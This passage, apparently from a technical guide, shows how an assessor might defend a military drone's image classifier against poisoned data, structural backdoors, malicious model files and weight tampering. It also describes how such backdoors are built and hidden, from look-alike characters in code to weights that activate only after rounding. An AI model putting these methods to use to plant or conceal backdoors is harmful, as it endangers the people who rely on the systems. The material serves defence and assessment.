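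Training a new network without the suspect group and then using it to classify that group gave the best results. A network that has never been trained on a panelled tank labelled "car" should classify it as a tank. If the new network gives most of the group a different label from the one in the dataset, the group is probably poisoned.

When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels. It also made no errors on a set of traffic signs, where the poisoned pictures were stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled "speed limit". The software can display each group as a mosaic of small pictures, and the mosaic of the suspect group clearly showed stop signs. The mosaic is probably the most useful output for an assessor, who can check it without knowing any statistics.

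All of these tests poisoned about a tenth of a class or more, whereas the 50 panelled tanks make up 1.2% of the drone's "civilian car" class. With so few tanks, clustering the class into two groups might separate cars in town from cars elsewhere instead of tanks from cars. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, clustering also separates the pictures poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

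### AutoDetect

AutoDetect, the screening method named in the TNO study's title, needs no trained classifier. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Liezenga and colleagues trained theirs on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes better than strange patterns.

AutoDetect measures the error at every pixel and averages it over each square slice of 25 by 25 pixels in a 320-by-320 image. It fits a normal distribution to the slice errors of clean reference images (99 for the military set). It then flags a new image if its worst slice lies above a chosen percentile of that distribution, with the 95th or higher suggested. A 95th-percentile threshold doesn't mean that AutoDetect will flag 5% of clean images, because it compares the worst of tens of thousands of overlapping slices with a distribution of single slices. An assessor has to measure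 the false-alarm rate on other clean images.

AutoDetect reached an area under the curve of 0.941 on the military vehicles, meaning that a random poisoned image had a 94.1% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. PAD, a method for locating patches, reached 0.902, and PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, reached 0.538. The military set is small, so AutoDetect's lead over PAD may be due to chance. PAD also needs no clean reference images, though it did much worse on the two everyday collections.

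The test also favoured the defender in other ways. Every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the test set was poisoned. The main patch was colourful, visible and inserted by software. With the standard slices, the area under the curve on everyday photographs fell to 0.802 for patches 20 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide. Using 15-pixel slices raised the result for the smaller patches to 0.831, but a defender doesn't know the size of the attacker's patch. Running several slice sizes would help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

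A panel on the drone's tank may span only six pixels in the full camera frame, and at that size AutoDetect would do no better than chance, so the developer should run it on the enlarged cut-outs. Even there, AutoDetect's autoencoder may rebuild a plain yellow panel more easily than a colourful pattern, which would make the plain panel harder to detect. Liezenga and colleagues didn't test whether removing the flagged images would have prevented the attack. For radar images, the developer would probably have to train a new autoencoder, because their grainy noise looks nothing like an everyday photograph.

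### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 200 of the drone's 20,000 images are poisoned, and that a screen catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. It flags

0.90 × 200 = 180 poisoned images and 0.10 × 19,800 = 1,980 clean ones.

Of the 2,160 flagged images, 180 are poisoned, or about one in twelve. If half the dataset were poisoned, as in the TNO test, about nine in ten images flagged by the same screen would be poisoned. The area under the curve would be the same in both cases, so an assessor can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect for each poisoned image found.

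The number of flags also isn't enough to tell whether an attack took place. A clean dataset would produce about 2,000 flags at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 2,160 at 10.8%, and nobody will know the rate that precisely for a new set of military images.

Deleting every flagged image would remove more than a tenth of the data and still leave 20 poisoned images. It is better to use the screen to choose which images people check first. A reviewer spending three seconds on each of the 2,160 flagged images would finish in less than two hours, and the 180 tanks labelled as cars would be hard to overlook.

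### Correct labels, ordinary objects and informed attackers

That review is easy because the labels are wrong. The table compares three ways of poisoning the drone's "civilian car" class. The entries for fuel drums and for activation clustering with correct labels are inferences from how the methods work.

| Check | Tank with a panel, labelled "car" | Car with a panel, labelled "car" | Tank with fuel drums, labelled "car" |
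|---|---|---|---|
| Independent relabelling | Finds it if the picture is in the sample | Only if the reviewer notes the panel | Finds it if the picture is in the sample |
| Spectral signatures | Good if poisoned pictures are numerous | Poor | Possible |
| Activation clustering | Good if poisoned pictures are numerous | Poor | Possible |
| AutoDetect | Good for large, contrasting patches | The same, because it ignores labels | Poor, because drums look normal |

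*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned pictures have correct labels. The researchers ran the screen only on the class that contained the 100 poisoned pictures, and it flagged 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned, although 135 pictures picked at random should have included about 15 poisoned ones. The screen looks for outliers in the network's representation, where the poisoned pictures hardly differed from the clean ones.

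Activation clustering can also miss poisoned pictures that are correctly labelled. Its best test is whether a new network gives the suspect group a different label, but the network can correctly label a real car with a panel on its roof as a car. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a defence against some of these clean-label attacks that compares each picture with its nearest neighbours in the representation. AutoDetect can still find a visible patch in a correctly labelled picture, but Liezenga and colleagues expect it to have little success against poisoning that uses no patch.

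AutoDetect finds nothing unusual in fuel drums on a mislabelled tank, and the obvious remedy is to correct the label. Accidental shortcuts are harder to find. In FedScoop's *Army looks to block data ‘poisoning’ in facial recognition, AI*, MaryAnne Fields of the US Army Research Office calls these "natural triggers" and gives the example of a man who wears a hat in every training photograph. She says they are more common in small datasets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers found by searching untampered models. The silhouette scores of clean and triggered sets overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. Those triggers weren't physical objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about drums and hats. Counting how often an object occurs with each label is still the better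 check.

An attacker may also know which screen the developer will use. Chen and colleagues considered this in 2018 and saw "no obvious way" around their method, arguing that a poisoner who doesn't control training can't predict the network's representations. They didn't test this. The clean-label result a year later weakens their argument, since that attack got past a closely related screen. That attack wasn't a full test, though, because an informed attacker would adjust the images until the chosen screen passed them.

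In the TNO tests, small patches escaped AutoDetect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was harder to detect than a checkerboard, so such an attacker would probably choose a small patch or one like the banana picture. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that patches that are hard to detect may also work less well as triggers, which would limit the attacker's options, but they didn't measure this. Until somebody does, the developer should not tell the contractor which screen, slice size or threshold it uses.

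## Choosing and inspecting the architecture

A dataset that passes every screen may still contain poisoned pictures, so the developer's choice of network also matters for security. Some designs make a backdoor easier to plant or harder to find, even with no malicious intent behind them. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the network's structure, and clean data and careful training won't remove it.

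### Spare capacity

A network with 25 million weights probably has far more than it needs to tell five vehicles apart, which leaves room for a rule about yellow panels without disturbing anything else. Scharf and colleagues compressed a radar classifier, their MSTAR model, by discarding the least informative parts first, and its accuracy didn't fall until it had lost about a quarter of its size. At 47% of its original size, it still scored 97.11%, compared with 99.05% for the full model.

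A smaller network is easier to inspect and test, but it can still be poisoned. In the simplified tank example, the rule for the panel needed only one weight.

Networks designed by automatic search are a poor choice for a component that somebody has to inspect, because their wiring is irregular and an extra connection is harder to notice. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, an Alan Turing Institute survey (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), cites work by Pang and colleagues in which such networks were often more vulnerable to poisoning and backdoors than hand-designed ones.

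### A backbone somebody else trained

The drone's developer reused the backbone's weights as well as its structure. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the BadEncoder attack, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, showed that a backdoor in a pre-trained backbone can pass to the classifiers others build on it, even for different tasks.

Whether the drone's classifier inherits such a backdoor depends partly on how much of the backbone the developer retrains. If the developer freezes the backbone and trains only the small final part, every backbone weight stays as the publisher set it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) backdoored networks for German traffic signs and then trained them further on Belgian signs. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, while one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass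 through the new images. Other backdoors may last longer, since Abbasi and colleagues cite an attack that alters the weights layer by layer to make the backdoor harder to erase.

The assessor should ask which layers the developer retrained and for how many passes. Training the same architecture from random weights would remove anything hidden in the downloaded weights, though it would probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate. The developer can measure the difference with one extra training run.

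### Filters, tiles and extra sensors

There is no good security reason to prefer convolutional networks to transformers, or the reverse. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, while transformers cut it into tiles and let distant tiles influence each other directly. A transformer might therefore link a panel at the edge of the image to the label more easily. But comparisons of the two on poisoned military sensor data are hard to find, and according to Childress and colleagues, researchers have planted structural backdoors in transformers too.

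Attackers can exploit downsampling, which reduces a picture to fewer pixels. If the software shrinks an 896-by-896 picture to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of sixteen, an attacker who controls those pixels controls what the network receives. A reviewer could see a truck in the full-size picture while the network receives a picture of a tank. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) mentions rescaling code as a normal component that attackers can exploit in this way. Averaging the pixels in each block makes this attack harder. Reviewers who relabel the drone's images should also look at the reduced versions, especially for large pictures from the web.

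A second sensor can help if each sensor has its own classifier. Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera, which can't detect the painted panel. In the thermal images, the 50 relabelled tanks would share no pattern that set them apart from other tanks, so the wrong labels would do little harm to the thermal classifier. If the two classifiers disagreed about a panelled tank, the software could alert the operator. A single network that takes in both images might instead learn to rely on the colour image whenever it contains a panel.

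In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into the architecture of models that answer questions about pictures. When they hid the trigger in the text alone, the models refused to answer in 98.7% to 100% of cases. A second input is therefore no protection in itself, since an attacker may need only one to control the answer. The result doesn't show what a network would learn from poisoned data, because the backdoor was built in rather than learned.

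### Reading a radar classifier without test images

The MSTAR model that Scharf and colleagues compressed is a tensor network, which stores an enormous table of weights as many small linked tables. Physicists developed the method to describe systems of many particles. The scores for an image *x* are

*f*(*x*) = *W* Φ(*x*),

where *W* is the table of weights and Φ turns each pixel into a short list of numbers, commonly two, and multiplies all the lists together. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, so with two numbers per pixel, *W* would have 2¹⁰²⁴ entries for each class if anyone wrote it out in full.

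This structure makes it possible to calculate how much information each pixel shares with the rest of the model. The calculation splits *W* into the part for that pixel and the part for everything else, which yields a set of coefficients α*ᵢ* whose squares add up to 1. The pixel's entropy is

*H* = −Σ α*ᵢ*² ln α*ᵢ*².

If one squared coefficient is 1 and the other is 0, the entropy is zero and the pixel doesn't affect the class. Squares of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.06, and two equal squares give 0.69, the maximum for two coefficients. The calculation uses only the weights, so the assessor doesn't need any images.

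To test it, Scharf and colleagues altered one background pixel in every image so that its brightness revealed the vehicle's class. The model trained on these images scored 99.3% on test images with the altered pixel and 92.68% on clean ones. The altered pixel's entropy was by far the largest in the picture. In their other test, the researchers had planted noise patterns in the background, and the entropies also showed that the model relied on them.

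A backdoor would be harder to spot with a tensor network than the tampering Scharf and colleagues tested. They altered every image, whereas the drone's poisoner altered 50 out of 20,000. The panel also appears in a different place in each picture, which would spread its influence over many pixels. Scharf and colleagues didn't train an ordinary neural network for comparison, and some of them work for Tensor AI Solutions or the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt, so an independent repeat would be useful. A radar developer could still train a tensor network on the same data as a second check for shortcuts. It would show which parts of the picture indicate the class, but not whether the fielded network uses them.

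### Many models and a vote

Most defences against poisoning work only against attacks similar to those their designers anticipated. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed an arrangement of models with a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned images look like.

A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* parts, based on that example alone. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new picture. A poisoned example can therefore influence only the model trained on its part.

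Suppose there are 50 parts, and that for a particular picture 38 models vote "tank", nine vote "military truck" and three vote for other classes. Inserting or removing one training example changes at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from tank to truck, which reduces the lead of 29 by two. After 14 such changes the vote would be 24 to 23, and the fifteenth could reverse it. In general, the number of insertions and removals that cannot change the answer is

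ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here (38 − 9)/2 is 14.5 and (38 − 9 − 1)/2 is 14, so the answer is 14 either way.

Altering an existing picture counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the same vote is safe against only seven altered pictures.

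The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the attack needs poisoned training data to succeed, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). However, it applies to one picture at a time, so the software has to count the votes again for each new picture. A guarantee based on a vote of 38 to 9 on a plain tank doesn't cover the same tank with a panel on its roof. The guaranteed answer can also be wrong, because 38 models can make the same mistake.

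The 50 panelled tanks in the drone's dataset would count as 100 changes. Guaranteeing that these changes can't alter an answer requires a lead of at least 200 votes, and therefore at least 200 models. If the dataset were split into 250 parts, each model would have only 80 pictures to learn from.

Levine and Feizi's results show how small parts affect accuracy. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test pictures were still guaranteed a correct answer. The pictures per part are the number of training pictures divided by the number of parts.

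| Dataset | Parts | Training pictures per part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |

A model can learn handwritten digits from 50 pictures, but traffic signs and photographs take more. For those two, splitting the training data into more parts weakened the guarantee and lowered accuracy, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. Fifty parts would leave each model 400 pictures for the drone, about 133 for the MSTAR training set that Scharf and colleagues used, and 29 for the TNO vehicle set. Classifiers trained this way on military datasets of this size will probably lose a lot of accuracy.

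Starting all 50 models from the downloaded backbone would help them learn from so few pictures. But the guarantee covers only the pictures the developer divided up, and a backdoor in the shared backbone could change all 50 votes at once. Fifty full-size models would also take 1.25 gigabytes instead of 25 megabytes and need about 50 times the computation, which is a lot for a small drone.

A variant that defends only against changed labels loses much less accuracy. Each model can learn from all the pictures without their labels, but it uses labels only from its own part. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right 90.33% of the time, and the results for half of the test pictures withstood 124 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the pictures themselves, so the variant suits the 11,000 pictures that the developer took and the contractor only labelled, but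 not the 5,000 that the contractor supplied.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original guarantee by using each example to train several models. Cleverer voting may not improve it much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are already close to the best possible if the individual models learn as much as they can from few examples. The conjecture is unproven, but it suggests that a developer who wants a stronger guarantee should look for models that need less data.

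### Backdoors in the structure

None of this helps if the attacker has put the backdoor into the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a connection to ordinary image networks. The connection carries the original image past the trainable layers and into a fixed calculation. When the image contains a small checkerboard, the calculation disrupts the later layers.

On CIFAR-10, the altered network classified 80.2% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an untampered one. With the checkerboard in the corner of the picture, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The researchers then discarded all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of 12 celebrities. The same retraining erased the backdoors they had put into the weights of other networks for comparison. The structural backdoor survived because training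 changes only the weights, and the added connection has none. The retrained network labelled every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

In this early version the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave, and accuracy on normal pictures fell slightly. Langford and colleagues removed both limits. They describe 12 types of structural backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker can choose the output. In their tests on CIFAR-10, all 12 worked every time and none reduced normal accuracy. Most needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code, and all but one slowed the network by only 3.5% to 8%.

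Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random start, and the weights were identical to the last bit, so no test of the weights alone can reveal this kind of backdoor.

These experiments used digital triggers on tiny photographs. A fixed calculation that tests for exact pixel values would probably miss a painted panel seen through haze from a moving drone. Langford and colleagues also built a backdoor that responds to an unusual mixture of classes in the network's output scores instead of to the picture itself. Such a mixture might be easier for an enemy to produce with real objects, but nobody seems to have tried it with a military sensor.

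An attacker can add a backdoor without touching the source code, so a reviewer who reads only that code would find nothing wrong. Before a model runs on a drone, software usually exports it as a computation graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, often in a format called ONNX. Childress and colleagues describe *ShadowLogic*, a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which a backdoor in the graph survived full retraining. They also cite reports of tampered export tools adding dormant branches to harmless architectures.

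It is unclear whether anyone has planted a structural backdoor outside a laboratory. According to Childress and colleagues, a scanner from the firm Protect AI checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 51,700 models for problems of all kinds, including some graphs that resemble structural backdoors. One was in a file called SoccerTwos.onnx. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches in these graphs, so they are not confirmed attacks.

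### Reading the code is not enough

TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden backdoors, left structural backdoors out of its tests because its researchers considered them easier to discover than backdoors in the weights. Unlike weights, the architecture is readable, so the buyer can check the network's definition on delivery and ask for a reason for any departure from a well-known published design. Because of this gap in the tests, when a method that TrojAI tested finds no backdoor in a model, that result is not evidence that the architecture is safe.

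People often miss backdoors when they have only the code to inspect. Langford and colleagues showed network definitions to 11 volunteers from a university computer science department, gave them two minutes for each and told them that some might contain a backdoor. The volunteers found the backdoor in about 37% of the cases where there was one. They also suspected a harmless component in 40% of the clean networks, so their suspicion was weak evidence of a backdoor. Before the warning, when asked to choose between two networks, the volunteers preferred the backdoored one in 33% of the pairs that contained one, mostly for reasons such as coding style.

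Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal, and two minutes is very short. The paper also reports 10 successful identifications out of 55, a total that seems to include the clean networks. Childress and colleagues describe the participants as professional reviewers, but five were undergraduates, five were doctoral students and one was a graduate.

Briglia and colleagues repeated the study with 14 more experienced practitioners, most of them doctoral students, and the results were worse. The participants had 15 minutes to inspect four files, two of which contained a backdoor, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the backdoors, and nobody found the other. They were given the relevant files, which in practice they would have to find first. The study is small, and its models process text and pictures, but a drone's classifier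 uses the same kind of code.

TrojAI's view is compatible with these experiments because the volunteers had no trusted original to compare with. A reviewer who has one can check whether a strange line appears in the original instead of judging whether it is malicious.

### Comparing the graph with a rebuilt one

The assessor first asks the developer for the exact name, publisher and version of the architecture. "ResNet" isn't precise enough, because Langford and colleagues found that popular versions of the same ResNet design differ from each other and from the original paper. Someone independent of the developer then obtains that version from its publisher and reviews the source code, including any changes made for the five vehicle classes. A search for unusual characters takes seconds and is worth doing. One backdoor in the Langford study used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like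 an ordinary "x", and only one of six people found it, even though the editing software displayed a warning.

Next, an engineer rebuilds the network from the reviewed source on a clean machine and exports it with the same export tool version and settings. The weights can be random, since only the structure matters. A program then compares each operation in the rebuilt graph with its counterpart in the delivered one, checking its type, settings, constants and where its inputs come from. Constants matter because some structural backdoors store the trigger in them.

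Langford and colleagues warn that torchviz, a common tool for viewing network graphs, draws only the parts that have weights, so most structural backdoors don't appear in its diagrams. Netron is another such tool, but large harmless networks can look alarming in any diagram. Diagrams are useful for understanding a difference after the program has found it.

The developer then has to explain each difference. The table shows an invented result for the drone.

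| Difference from the rebuilt graph | Developer's explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations rescale the colours at the start | The developer moved this step out of the preprocessing code | Accept after checking the numbers |
| A simpler function replaces one activation function | The drone's chip doesn't support the original | Accept if the tool's documentation confirms it |
| A second output delivers the backbone's representation | Engineers used it for debugging | Remove it |
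| Six operations without weights lead from the picture to the final scores | "It came with the download" | Reject the file |

Any non-standard path from input to output needs a specific reason, particularly if it contains no learned weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting every architecture that connects the input directly to the output, but that rule would miss the later backdoor that reads only the output scores. Langford and colleagues offer a broader rule. An attacker who doesn't know the final weights can only use data whose meaning is predictable, namely the raw picture, the output scores and the output of any frozen backbone. The assessor should follow each of these through the graph and check everything that uses it. If the developer froze the downloaded backbone, its publisher knows what every layer computes, so the whole backbone needs checking.

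Banning particular operations doesn't work. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a basic logic gate from four ordinary operations. They recommend looking instead for several fixed operations in a row and keeping a list of harmless exceptions. Reviewers can practise planting a backdoor in a small network and then defending against it, using the web-based exercises in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron, 2024).

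If the comparison finds differences that nobody can explain, the developer can discard the delivered graph and load the delivered weights into the rebuilt one. This removes any backdoor in the graph, even an undetected one, and should not change accuracy. If accuracy falls, or if the weights file contains numbers that don't fit anywhere in the rebuilt network, the assessor should find out why. Briglia and colleagues stored part of their backdoor in extra numbers of this kind.

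Converting the model for the drone's chip changes the graph again, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison on the converted file. A compiler then translates the graph into instructions for the chip, and it may insert a backdoor as it does so, as in the ImpNet attack that Childress and colleagues describe. Finding that backdoor requires analyzing the compiled instructions.

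## Checking and protecting the model files

The drone's model starts as a downloaded file and ends as a different file on a chip, and someone could alter it at any step in between. Comparing the model's graph with a rebuilt one checks the network's structure, but not whether the file contains code that runs when opened or whether its weights are the ones that training produced. The table covers the file's path from download to first flight.

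| Step | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the backbone | The file is an altered copy | Compare its hash or signature with the publisher's |
| Opening it for the first time | The file runs hidden code | Scan it, then open it on an isolated machine with a restricted loader |
| Training it further | Somebody edits or swaps the weights | Hash every saved version and log who wrote it |
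| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | The rounded model misbehaves where the original didn't | Repeat the conversion independently and compare the two versions' answers |
| Compiling for the chip | The compiled model misbehaves where the rounded one didn't | Run the tests on the chip itself |
| Installing it on the drone | The technician installs another file | Read the file back from the drone and compare its hash |
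| Flying | Memory errors or an intruder change some weights | Check the hash and a few images with known answers at every start |

### Files that run code when somebody opens them

Some model files contain only numbers, while others also contain instructions. The most common format with instructions is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which the PyTorch training library uses. A pickle file is a list of small commands that the loading software runs in sequence to rebuild the model. Most of these commands create harmless things such as lists, but some can import and call almost any function on the computer, because complicated objects need this to rebuild themselves. If that function passes commands to the operating system, those commands can do anything the user could do, and they run while the model is still loading.

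*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious models on Hugging Face have collected details of the victim's computer, stolen credentials and opened connections for remote control. Almost all of them used the pickle format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring that found 91 malicious models in three months, a small number for a hub with over two million models. For the drone, the main danger is that code hidden in such a model would run on the developer's training machine, where it could alter the images, the labels and every later version of the weights.

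Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the lower figure doesn't show a steep decline. Developers looking for a well-tried image backbone will often choose one from an older repository.

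The simplest remedy is a format that stores only weights, such as SafeTensors, which has been through independent security audits. Such a file doesn't include the architecture code, so the developer has to get that separately. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this code can also be malicious. The drone's assessor has already had somebody review the code. Publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository beside the SafeTensors copy, so the assessor should check which one the developer's script opens.

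If a model exists only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can open it while allowing only functions from a short approved list. PyTorch has used such a loader by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's list on 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would refuse. Some software libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. A text search for that setting in the developer's scripts and libraries takes a few minutes.

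PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, works out a separate list of approved functions for each software library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and opened 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. According to Qin and colleagues, it refused 36 of the 51 harmless models from the YOLO family, which includes both detectors in the TNO experiments. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to open a refused file without protection.

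The table shows how the common formats compare. The entry for SafeTensors follows Kellas and colleagues, and the others follow Digregorio and colleagues.

| Format | Can opening it run code? | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| SafeTensors | No, it holds only weights | Where did the architecture code come from? |
| PyTorch pickle, restricted loader | The loader is meant to prevent it | Has any library switched the restriction off? |
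| PyTorch pickle, unrestricted | Yes, by design | Why does the developer need it? |
| Keras, current format in safe mode | The loader is meant to prevent it, but researchers got past it | Which version of Keras opens the file? |
| Keras, older HDF5 format | Yes, unless a recent version blocks it | Can the developer convert it? |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, by design | Did it come from outside? |
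| ONNX | Unlikely, because it allows only a limited set of operations | Does it need extension libraries? |

The entries for Keras, another widely used library, show why the format's name isn't enough. Keras's safe mode is supposed to stop a file from running hidden code, and the current format describes the network in plain text. But Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and a similar tool called Skops that each let a file run any code. In one case, the text could name a function that runs other programs as if it were a layer of the network, and Keras would call it. In another, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for older files without warning. When the researchers reported this, Google's security team told them not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The Keras maintainers fixed the second flaw in version 3.11.3, so the assessor should note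 the loader's version as well as the format.

### What scanners miss

A scanner inspects a model file without opening it in the training library. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of scanners, distinguishes them from loaders like PickleBall, which enforce rules while the file opens. It also measures how often a scanner finishes, which matters because a developer can easily mistake a failed scan for a clean result.

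Scanners differed widely in Qin and colleagues' tests. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file it could read. ModelScan raised few false alarms but couldn't scan about three files in ten. It also missed every example of an attack in which the file alters a lookup table and then uses a harmless-looking number to fetch a dangerous function. None of the three could scan a set of malicious files packaged so that the training library can read their pickle commands but scanners can't.

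Qin and colleagues' scanner traces the commands in a model file without running them and judges each function by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They built both the scanner and the collection, so an independent test could give worse results. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in Keras and Skops, and report that attackers could have distributed files exploiting them without the Hugging Face scanners detecting the files.

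All these tools look for malicious code. A clean scan doesn't show whether the model has the yellow-panel backdoor, because a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers.

For the drone, the developer can open the downloaded file on a machine with no network connection or stored passwords, save only the weights as a SafeTensors file, and wipe the machine. The new file contains none of the original's code. That code could still have altered the weights while it ran, so this protects the developer's computers but doesn't show that the model is trustworthy.

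### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. This protects the file wherever somebody could swap it, provided the developer repeats the check before each use.

A signature shows who released a file, but it doesn't show that the contents are sound. The signature is still valid if the backbone's publisher trained in a rule for yellow panels before signing the file, if a thief signed an altered file with a stolen key, or if somebody installs last year's version with a fault that the developer has since corrected. The assessor should ask who can use the key, where they keep it, and whether the drone refuses outdated versions.

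Every conversion produces a new file that the old signature doesn't cover. The publisher's signature on the backbone therefore no longer applies after the developer's first training step. After that, the developer has to sign each version and record the input file, output file, tool and settings for each conversion. With this record, a second engineer can repeat the rounding on a clean machine. If both results have the same hash, the first engineer didn't add anything, although both could have used the same compromised tool. Some tools write the date into the file, so two conversions can have different hashes even without tampering. In that case, the engineers should compare the weights and the graph directly.

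A bill of materials lists the model's components, such as the datasets, the backbone and the software libraries, with their versions and hashes. It is most useful after an incident elsewhere, such as the compromise of a PyTorch component in 2022, because the developer can look up whether the drone's model was built with the affected library. But the list contains only what the supplier knows and chooses to disclose. A contractor that secretly passed its labelling to another firm won't list that firm, and a poisoned dataset looks like any other entry. The assessor can test the list by picking five entries, asking for the files and checking their hashes against the list.

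### Changing the weights without the training data

Securing the training images doesn't protect a model from somebody who can write to the finished weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* by altering finished networks without any of the original training data. They computed a trigger that strongly activated a few chosen neurons in a network, generated substitute training images from that network, and briefly retrained it so that those neurons led to the output they wanted. The attack took minutes to hours. Afterwards the trigger worked nearly every time, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed.

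An attacker may not need to train the network. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors by editing the weights directly. The backdoors succeeded more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four architectures, and they evaded many of the defences designed for poisoned models. Screening the drone's images would not detect either kind of attack.

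An attacker can also change the weights after they have been loaded into the drone's memory. A weight of 5, for example, is stored in 8 bits as 00000101, and flipping the first bit changes it to 10000101, or −123. One way to flip bits, called Rowhammer, is to access neighbouring rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes a bit. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2020) worked out which bits would matter most in an image classifier. They flipped 84 bits out of 88 million, which made the classifier give the target label to 92% of test images with a trigger. To do this on the drone, an attacker would need to run software on its computer and know where each weight is stored in memory, so this attack is far less likely than someone editing a file.

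Bit flips in working memory don't change the file's hash. To detect them, the software can hash the loaded weights again during flight, and error-correcting memory repairs most single flips. Testing the model on ten stored images with known answers at each startup takes fewer resources and reveals severe damage, but a backdoor would leave those answers unchanged.

The assessor should compare the weights in the delivered model with the last version that the training software saved. They should match exactly before rounding. If the developer froze the backbone, its weights should also match the downloaded ones exactly, and a program can compare 25 million numbers in seconds. If the developer retrained the backbone, all its weights will have changed slightly, so the assessor can't use this comparison and must instead confirm from the log of saved versions that nobody altered them between training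 steps.

### Why the rounded model can behave differently

Even when the full-precision weights match, the model on the drone contains different numbers. To convert weights to 8-bit integers, the software chooses a step size *s* and replaces each weight *w* with

*q* = round(*w*/*s*),

so that the network calculates with *s* × *q* instead of *w*. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.0054 becomes 0.01 and a weight of −0.0045 becomes zero.

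Each change is tiny, but many can add up. In the simplified tank example, the single weight *b* on the yellow panel caused the backdoor. Suppose *b* is instead the sum of 1,000 weights of 0.0054 and 1,200 weights of −0.0045. At full precision the sum is 5.4 − 5.4 = 0, so the panel has no effect. Rounding changes the weights to 0.01 and 0, so the sum becomes 10 − 0 = 10, which in the earlier example gave a panelled tank a car score of 99.3%. An assessor who tested the full-precision model with the right yellow panel would find nothing.

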